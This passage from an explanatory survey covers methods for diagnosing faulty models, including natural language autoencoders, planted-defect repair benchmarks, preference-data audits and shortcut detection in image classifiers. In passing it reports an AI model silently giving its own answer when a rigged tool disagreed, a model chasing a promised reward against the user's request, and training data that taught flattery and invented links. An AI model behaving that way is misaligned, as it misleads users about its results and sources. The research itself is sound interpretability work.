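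But the result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of zero evidence and no tag, the patient's evidence contributes +0.4. With a typical patient as the baseline, who has evidence of 0.5 and no tag, it contributes 2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.6, because this patient has less evidence of disease than usual. Both figures are correct, but someone who sees only the heat map may not know which baseline it uses. The map also can't show that a hospital tag is medically irrelevant, or how the network came to rely on it.

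### Putting activations into words

The cause of a language model's error is often hard to locate. An odd reply may depend on a whole conversation, and a score for each word doesn't show how the model interpreted those words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in May, presents a different tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences.

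A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation, here a long list of numbers that the model computed at one point in a text, and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other sees only this description and tries to rebuild the numbers. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, the loss is

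L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8. If one description leads to a rebuilt activation of 0.6 and 0.7, the error is 0.1² = 0.01. If another leads to 0.8 and 0.6, the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Training makes descriptions like the better one more likely.

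The rebuilding model learns from this error in the usual way. The describing model learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out several descriptions and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller error. To measure progress, the researchers calculate

1 − L ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean),

which is 0 if the rebuilding model always guesses the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

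This loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the rebuilding improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising the describing model for drifting too far from its starting point. They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made the rebuilding only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

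The rebuilding model is also useful for testing a hypothesis. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of Claude's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and also changed related words such as "carrot". They then rebuilt the activation from both versions of the description and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

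A change derived from the word "mouse" might simply make that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit named no number. The user asked for an odd number, but the model had been told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the activation to match, odd numbers became much more common. A random change to the activation had less effect. However, the behaviour was fragile from the start, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

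### Unprompted replies in Russian

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish, without being asked to. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the user's mention of vodka did not seem to be the trigger. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an autoencoder over the text, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

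They then searched the descriptions from five such conversations, each with a different language, for language names. The language of the eventual reply came up persistently, long before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The idea that the user was not a native English speaker also recurred in the descriptions.

That suggested a fault in the training data. At one stage of training, a model learns from example prompts paired with good replies. If someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, the model would learn to guess a writer's native language from slight cues and answer in it. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

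The autoencoder led to the hypothesis that the training data paired English prompts with foreign-language replies. A simple language-detection program can find such pairs, but it is hard to see what else would have prompted anyone to look for them. The paper does not report the last steps of the procedure, which are to remove the faulty examples, retrain the model and count the foreign-language replies. The malformed data are a very plausible explanation, but without that experiment nobody can tell whether they were the whole cause.

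### The tool that returned 492

Automated tests had also shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising output from a software tool. In one example, the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model replied with 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. A user would have wrongly believed that 491 came from the tool.

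The model might have been deliberately deceptive, or it might have worked out the answer itself and relied on that. The descriptions supported the second explanation, suggesting that the model had computed 491 before it used the tool and returned to that number when it wrote the reply. They referred to deception and an incorrect result only at the point where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

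They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly a model's internal features influence a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem. It influenced the reply more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output. This supports the account of where 491 came from. The only evidence about deception is the wording of the descriptions and when that wording appeared.

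Such wording is unreliable because the descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. When the researchers had another model check many of the descriptions' claims against the original texts, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and place little weight on single details. By this standard, a mention of deception at only one point in a reply is weak evidence.

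More training did not reduce the share of false claims. The describing model is a complete language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. These checks also cover only claims about the text that the model had read. The error rate is unknown for claims such as that the model suspected its user was Russian, because there is no record to check them against.

The method also takes a lot of computation because it writes about 500 tokens, or short pieces of text, for every activation. This makes it impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Investigators must already have a rough idea of where to look. Even so, it has helped audit models before release, and it seems well suited to producing ideas that other methods can test.

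### Heat maps and planted defects

When a real model goes wrong, nobody knows the true cause in advance, so a method that finds a plausible but false cause may look successful. Researchers can avoid this by planting a defect and checking whether the method reveals it. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods this way on image classifiers with four kinds of defect. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers with the same kinds of defect. Each participant saw the models' predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. For a sound model, the median ratings with the three methods were 4, 4 and 3.

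| Planted defect | Heat maps | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| All birds appear against sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | Highlighted the background | Unsure, with median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 |
| One training image in ten has the wrong label | Looked much as they did with correct labels | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Random weights replace trained ones | Barely changed for several methods when only the later layers were random | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
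| The images are of a kind the model never trained on | Sometimes resembled the maps of a suitable model | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

The methods were good at exposing the false association with the background, but participants handled this defect worse than the others. Most noticed that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. In the other cases, participants recognized the defect from wrong breed names and paid little attention to the maps.

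Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the participants relied on the predictions partly because they could recognise dogs, and might behave differently with images they could not judge. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only heat maps for image classifiers, but its result for random weights is still a useful warning. A map that looks the same after the weights in half of the network are randomised can't explain what that half does.

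### Agents that repair damaged networks

*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, November 2026) set a much harder test, in which AI agents had to repair networks by editing the weights directly. Another AI agent had planted two or three defects in each of 42 public networks, which had up to 230 million weights and were built for tasks such as language, image classification and speech. In a small example with a classifier of handwritten digits, one defect made six neurons respond to the mirror image of their usual pen strokes. Another made the next layer read those neurons' outputs in the wrong order.

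The defects had to be hard to spot from the weights alone and exactly reversible, and undoing any one of them had to restore less than 20% of the lost performance. The agents got 25 minutes and could run the network 50 times. They could not retrain it, and nobody told them that it was damaged, although they saw its score and that of a healthy network with the same design. The researchers scored each repair on test data that the agents had not seen:

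recovery = (repaired score − damaged score) ÷ (original score − damaged score).

If damage lowers a classifier's accuracy from 71% to 12% and an agent brings it back to 49%, the agent has recovered 37 of the 59 lost points, or 63%. The best of the 19 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% on average and solved 30 or 31 of the 42 problems, where solving a problem means recovering at least 75%. The next best model recovered 49% on average, and most recovered between 10% and 38%. The field is moving fast, since no model released before September 2026 solved more than one problem.

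The models found the damage more easily than they repaired it. Thirteen of the 19 edited or correctly named a damaged part in at least two-thirds of their trials. The most common failure was to make a correct repair and then undo it, usually because the score had not improved. In one text classifier with two defects, both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly repaired the first. Fable undid its repair when the score stayed the same, but Astra kept its own because the repaired layers now looked like the healthy ones, and then found the second defect.

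This reveals a weakness in the step of testing a hypothesis by changing one part. If a network has a single fault, a correct repair should help at once. If it has two faults and either is enough to spoil the output, repairing one may change nothing, and an engineer who looks only at the score will drop a correct hypothesis. Evidence from inside the network can prevent this mistake. The agents also did much better with more time, as three of them showed on nine of the problems:

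| Model | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% | 50% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 27% | 58% |

These are strong results for a task that requires both finding and repairing a fault, and they make automated debugging look much more practical than it did a year earlier. But real faults may be harder to find and repair, because the planted ones were small and exactly reversible, and the agents knew what a healthy network would score. A habit a model picks up from bad training data, like the replies in Russian, has no original weights to restore. Faro and colleagues also note that all their defects belong to one family, and that the agent that designed them may favour some kinds over others.

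### Looking for faults in the training data

Since the cause often lies in the data, developers could look there before they train the model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) do this for preference data, which pairs a preferred reply to each prompt with a rejected one. Training on such data makes a model's replies more like the preferred ones, including in ways nobody intended. For example, if the preferred replies happen to contain more bold type, the model will probably use more of it.

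The researchers examined Dolci, a widely used open dataset. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify the features in each reply, grouped those that tend to occur together, and found which groups were more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones. They predicted that training would strengthen these groups. Then they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and compared its replies before and after training. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed (R² = 0.9). For changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%, probably because some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

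In some of the bad examples the search found, the preferred reply complied with an unsafe request, and models trained on the data did refuse fewer harmful requests than before. Other examples taught the model to flatter people who proposed speculative theories of physics, or to add web links to replies on sensitive topics. Almost all the links the trained model produced were invented.

Repairing these problems was harder than finding them. One approach changes the reward that the model receives in training:

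new reward = old reward − λ × (strength of the unwanted feature),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With the sign reversed, the same formula strengthens a feature that developers want. This method fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse harmless ones, in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For four narrower faults, including the flattery and the links, the best available repair reduced the behaviour on average, but only the result for invented links was statistically reliable.

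A likely reason is that the features are not independent. For instance, repairs aimed at bold type also reduced emoji and tables. When Bhalla and colleagues removed examples of questionable fan fiction, training still made the model somewhat more willing to write it, perhaps because other examples taught related behaviour. They could predict quite accurately what the data would teach a model, but they often could not remove one behaviour without changing others.

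### What would prove a diagnosis wrong

Bhalla and colleagues made predictions that training could have contradicted. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that many debugging claims are not falsifiable, meaning that no test could, even in principle, show them to be wrong. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos complained that much interpretability research used heat maps and similar pictures to build intuition without stating a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. For example, someone who sees a heat map highlight a dog's ear can say that the network "looks at the ear", but this may only redescribe the picture.

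Methods that change a model's activations do better, because the change can at least fail to have the expected effect. Lee and colleagues still find three common problems with these methods. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, so its role remains unclear. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. In one case, a feature linked to refusals in chat conversations did not generalise to ordinary web text.

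Finally, several explanations may fit the same evidence. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training texts contain male doctors but no other doctors or men. One of its neurons is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word in Spanish. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it might detect men, which would not. Examples like those in the training data can't distinguish these explanations, because "doctor" and "man" always occur together there. A sentence about a male nurse could, since only a neuron that detects men should respond to it.

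In their view, a falsifiable debugging claim must name a part of the model that behaves consistently, predict what will happen when someone changes it, and set clear criteria for success and failure. The claim that the tag caused the X-ray program's diagnosis meets this standard because it predicts that the score will fall below zero without the tag, and it is wrong if the score doesn't. With a real network, the test would also need a control, because covering any part of an image may confuse the network. An engineer could cover a patch of the same size elsewhere and check that the diagnosis stays the same.

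Pomerleau's diagnosis can be tested in a similar way. If the network steered by the grass, shifting the grass in a recorded image while leaving the road in place should change the steering. Faro and colleagues' results complicate such tests because a correct repair may not improve the score while another fault remains. A failed repair therefore refutes a diagnosis only if the diagnosis implied that this repair would be enough. A more careful diagnosis would also specify what should change inside the network, such as which layers will look normal again.

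Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" was a small test of this kind. The model still replied in Russian, so the word "vodka" was not a necessary trigger. If malformed examples caused the behaviour, a model trained without them should switch languages much less often, while removing an equal number of other examples should make little difference. Developers could test this by repeating only the training stage that used the malformed examples, without retraining the whole model.

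## Finding models that are right for the wrong reasons

A model that relies on a shortcut may score well for a long time before anyone sees it fail, so developers may have to find the shortcut without an error to guide them. Four cases from medicine and image recognition made this problem widely known. In three of them, data from elsewhere could show that something was wrong, but in the oldest case it probably would not have.

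### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a single weight. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

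The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients. Another of their models consisted of readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained, for example about pregnant women, who might also receive more aggressive treatment.

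Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if doctors treated them at home, that only 5% die in intensive care, and that 11% of other patients die. If nearly all asthmatic patients go to intensive care, a model that predicts 5% for them matches the records. But the hospital wants to know the risk for an asthmatic patient it sends home, which is 20%.

Testing the model on new patients would not have exposed this mistake, because they would have received the same care. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana pointed out that a model scores better on the test set if it learns the pattern. The same would be true of records from another hospital if doctors there also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. Caruana considers the model good for a health insurer, which presumably wants to predict deaths under the usual care.

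The project found the pattern only because one of its models was simple enough to read. For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 patients with a model that was both readable and accurate. It calculates

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …,

where training finds a separate curve f for each of 46 facts about the patient and for ten pairs of facts. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)) then turns the score into a probability. Because the model only adds up its terms, a doctor can inspect each curve separately. Its AUC was 0.857, better than the 0.843 of logistic regression.

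The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor who agrees can delete the term from the model or redraw the curve. Someone with medical knowledge still has to recognise that a pattern is dangerous. The approach also needs inputs that are meaningful individually, unlike the pixels of a photograph.

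### Snow, message headers and a copyright tag

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains single predictions without looking inside the model. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, hides different combinations of them, and records how the model's answer changes. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, and the weights indicate which patches mattered.

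Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether LIME explanations, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, help people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. The mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw the LIME explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

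This is a large change, but the same students answered twice and there was no control group, so some may have reconsidered only because someone asked them again. The study also didn't test whether students would wrongly reject a good classifier, because it didn't include one. Nearly half the students had already suspected that the classifier relied on snow after seeing only the two mistakes, so an ordinary test with a few such exceptions would have done much to reveal the problem.

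The highlighted patches may not show what the model relied on. LIME hid each patch by filling it with its average colour, and *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that a patch of snow still looks like snow when filled this way. Hiding the snow may therefore change the model's prediction very little, even if the model relies on snow. The 60 test photographs are better evidence of the shortcut than the highlighted patches.

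A less artificial example in the same paper is a program that sorts internet discussion posts into Christian and atheist ones. It got 94.0% right on its test set, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were atheist. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, the program's accuracy dropped to 57.3%. After the researchers removed many such words by hand and retrained it, its accuracy rose to 69.0% on the web pages but fell to 88.6% on the original test, so, as with the grass model, the worse version had the higher test score.

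Testing on new data would have revealed this shortcut, but reading the program's mistakes might not have. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on these posts without noticing the problem. With LIME, people who knew nothing about machine learning could pick out words to remove, and about 11 minutes of this produced a program that did much better on the web pages.

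*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known shortcut that researchers discovered by accident. The paper compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test scores. For horses, the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag that nobody had noticed.

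The researchers then tested the explanation by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older classifier became much less confident, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The collection's own test photographs could not reveal the problem because they contained the same tags. Testing on photographs from elsewhere would probably have lowered the score for horses, but it would not have shown why.

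### COVID-19 and the marks on X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and traced the high accuracy to the data. All 408 X-rays of infected patients came from a collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 other X-rays came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore separate the infected patients from the rest using any difference between the two collections, even one unrelated to the disease.

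On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler models lost as much, and counting only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease made no difference. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the other collection, even though their positive and negative training examples came from the same region.

The new data revealed a problem, and explanations helped to identify it. Heat maps highlighted the lungs in some cases, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the shoulders. The researchers trained another network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed the letters too.

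To check this, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by

e^13.85 ≈ 1,000,000.

For the positive image, the log-odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's odds more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more.

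Even the lower score on the Spanish X-rays overstated how well the network detected disease. If infected patients sit or stand differently from others in both collections, a network that relies on posture keeps part of its score in the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found such a difference and concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) also named text markers and patient positioning as the shortcuts when it announced the published version of the study.

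Later work checked the data instead of the networks. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each recognise one shortcut, such as the sharpness of the image. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. Positive and negative X-rays differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Developers can run this check before they train their own model, but it only detects shortcuts they have thought of.

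### A controlled test with planted shortcuts

Famous discoveries of shortcuts don't show how often a method misses them. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts, as they had planted defects in their 2020 study. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of growth, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background. For example, they might put the letters "MGH" on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty.

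They then confirmed that a model used the shortcut by calculating its spurious score. They took images without the mark that the model had put in some other class, added the mark, and counted how many moved to the marked class:

spurious score = images that move to the marked class ÷ images tested.

If the model's prediction changes to "pre-puberty" for 450 of 500 X-rays when the tag appears, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model defective if it scored above 0.85 for one of the marks, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all marks and classes.

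The three measures of detection used for heat maps each score the similarity between two maps. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, and scores above 0.75 mean high similarity.

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Defective model's map of a marked image, and an ideal map that highlights only the mark | The map exposes the shortcut |
| Cause for concern | Defective and normal models' maps of an unmarked image | The map gives no warning |
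| False alarm | Defective and normal models' maps of a marked image | An engineer may reject a normal model |

The next table gives the results for hand X-rays with four attribution methods.

| Shortcut and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
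| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When a picture contained the tag, the maps highlighted it fairly well, but they did not reveal the blur even in blurred pictures. They also produced false alarms. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map that highlights only the tag, compared with 0.71 for defective models, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model used it.

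The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Most are low, which means the two models' maps differed even on unmarked images. But no one could identify the tag from this difference, because the tag isn't in those images. An engineer who has only one model also has no normal copy to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a chosen concept. The user supplies example images of the concept, such as X-rays with a tag. TCAV finds the direction in the network's activations that separates these images from others, then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the score for the class. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints,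 TCAV gave similar results for defective and normal models.

A third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on an answer. If an engineer looked up the ranking for a tagged X-ray, many other tagged X-rays would be near the top. But the engineer would have to choose a tagged X-ray and notice that the images shared the tag.

In the last part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged dog-breed classifiers. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings on the 1-to-5 scale from the 2020 study, where 5 is the strongest recommendation.

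| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Defective model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV clearly rejected the defective model. Heat maps and TCAV made the uninformed group more cautious, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 means uncertainty and would not necessarily stop a release.

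The methods could thus confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspected, but did not reliably reveal an unknown one. To see the tag in a heat map, an engineer must happen to choose an image that has one and ask about the class it belongs to. If a share p of the images contains the shortcut, the chance of seeing it at least once among n randomly chosen maps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Someone who checks heat maps for 20 randomly chosen images has a 99% chance of seeing at least one image with the shortcut if it appears in a fifth of them, as the copyright tag did in the horse images, but only an 18% chance if it appears in 1%. The horse tag shows that a heat map can reveal something nobody suspected, but the tag was easy to find because it was common, visible and confined to one corner.

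### Searching without a suspicion

Lapuschkin and colleagues also computed a heat map for every image in a class and grouped similar maps, so that a person only had to look at the groups. For horses, the older classifier's maps formed four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

The same analysis revealed a second shortcut, this time in the neural network. The researchers had padded the edges of the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding, and its answers changed considerably when the researchers altered it. They had missed this shortcut when they inspected heat maps by hand for all 20 classes, but found it by grouping the heat maps.

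Another approach hides one kind of object at a time instead of using heat maps. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, examined a network that detects tennis rackets. Hiding the people in photographs that contained both people and rackets changed the network's prediction 63% of the time. The network found 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people, but only 41.2% in those without. In one example, the heat map seemed to show that the person didn't matter, yet the network missed the racket once the person was hidden.

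The program tries every pair of objects and ranks the results, so nobody has to suspect in advance that the network relies on people. It can also find negative patterns, such as a network learning that a cat in the picture means there is no tie. But it needs a dataset in which someone has outlined every object, and it can't find a shortcut, such as a blur, that isn't one of the outlined objects.

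### Grouping a model's errors

If a shortcut causes mistakes, the mistakes should have something in common. Error-grouping methods, also known as slice discovery, start by converting each test image into a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. A widely used method called Domino then forms groups according to appearance, the right label and the model's answer. The fit of an image to a group is proportional to

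P(appearance) × [P(right label) × P(model's answer)]^γ,

where each P is the probability of that property within the group. With γ = 0, the groups depend only on appearance. A larger γ puts more weight on images that the model gets wrong in the same way. A person or a language model then describes what the images in each group share.

Researchers usually score these methods by their precision at 10, the share of planted cases among the ten most typical images of a group. One benchmark contains 886 such tests, 520 of which use photographs of faces with planted associations between attributes such as lipstick. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) found that in some of these tests the model did better on the supposedly difficult group than on average, so planting an association doesn't guarantee that the model fails because of it.

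Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, excluded such cases by requiring an accuracy gap of at least 10%. They planted three kinds of fault in chest X-ray classifiers. One classifier was trained to detect collapsed lungs on images in which tubes and other devices appeared mainly in patients without the condition. Another was trained on very few side views of enlarged hearts, and a third on wrong labels. The table compares grouping with pooling all the errors.

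| Planted fault | Pooled errors | Grouped by image | Best combination of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices as a shortcut | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Rare side views | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Wrong labels | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

For the shortcut, grouping by image put only about one more relevant X-ray in the top ten than pooling did. The 0.91 for side views came from using the file's technical data, which recorded the viewing angle. All the scores for grouping are somewhat optimistic because each is for the best of up to five groups, and the researchers could identify the best one only because they knew the planted fault. But words from the medical reports gave useful clues, as "tube" and "line" stood out in the groups for the shortcut and "lateral" in those for side views.

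Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, report higher scores with a type of network that first predicts concepts people have labelled, such as "medium size" or "lake background", then chooses its answer from these predictions alone. Their method identifies the concepts that contribute most to the network's errors and groups the errors by those concepts. They tested it on four image datasets with known problems. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land.

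| Dataset | Domino, ordinary network | Domino, concept network | CB-SLICE, concept network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

These are strong results, and the method also found errors that nobody had planted, such as often reading a 3 on the right as a 2. It also diagnosed the bird errors more precisely. The network correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water, so the background alone did not cause the errors. The network had wrongly judged many of the misclassified birds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds are waterbirds. But the labels already included the background for Waterbirds and the planted colour for the digits. The method searches a list of concepts efficiently, but it would probably do worse if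 the list did not include the true cause.

Error grouping also works only where a model's predictions disagree with the data. It could not have found the asthma pattern, because the records agreed with the model's predictions. According to *VISLIX* (2025), methods designed for classifying whole images are poorly suited to detecting objects within them, where both the object and its surroundings matter. This limits their use in driving systems, whose cameras must detect vehicles and people in crowded scenes.

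### Generated images and lists of concepts

Feature synthesis doesn't depend on errors in a test set, because it creates its own images. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly uses the gradient of a neuron's activation to change the pixels a little,

new pixel = old pixel + step size × gradient,

until the neuron responds strongly. If a neuron that supports the answer "waterbird" responds most to pictures of waves, an engineer has a reason to test the background. The program can do the same with the network's final score for a class. But the resulting pictures may be hard to recognise, and someone has to notice what is wrong with them.

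*UNBOX* (2026) automates this last step and needs only a classifier's output probabilities. Whenever the classifier assigns a generated image to the chosen class with high confidence, a model that handles both images and text describes the image in five short phrases. The program then ranks the phrases for each class by how often they occur. The researchers used these phrases to correct a classifier trained on Waterbirds. The corrected classifier reached 88.6% accuracy on the group of birds it handled worst, which is competitive with methods that use the network's internals or its data. This accuracy is only indirect evidence of how reliably the phrases identify a planted shortcut, because it measures how well the repair worked.

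Recent work has also made it easier to check a long list of concepts that a model might wrongly rely on, without raising false alarms. Many existing methods test whether a concept can be read from a network's activations. They can raise a false alarm when the concept often occurs with the right answer in the audit images. If most melanomas in those images have the dark edge of a microscope lens around them, a network that recognises melanoma will seem to represent the edge too, even if it ignores the edge.

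Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, avoid this by considering all the concepts together. Their method measures how much a layer's activations vary between images and divides that variation into parts:

shares of the listed concepts + share of the right answer + unexplained share = 1.

Where two concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared part to the stronger one. The researchers tested this on skin-cancer classifiers by adding a microscope edge to between 0 and 90% of the melanomas in the training images. As more melanomas had the edge, its share of the listed concepts and answers in the network's final output rose from about 0 to 43%. They also audited a network trained without the edge, using images in which the edge appeared with melanoma more and more often. ICON's figure for the edge stayed below 1%, but an older method's rose to as much as 12%.

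In a simulation with 100 possible concepts, only 15 affected the network. ICON's error in the layer before the output was 0.22, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (complete disagreement), compared with 0.39 for the best competing method. Rane and colleagues then examined a network for recognising binge drinkers from brain scans, which was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON identified the person's sex as a shortcut, and separate checks supported this.

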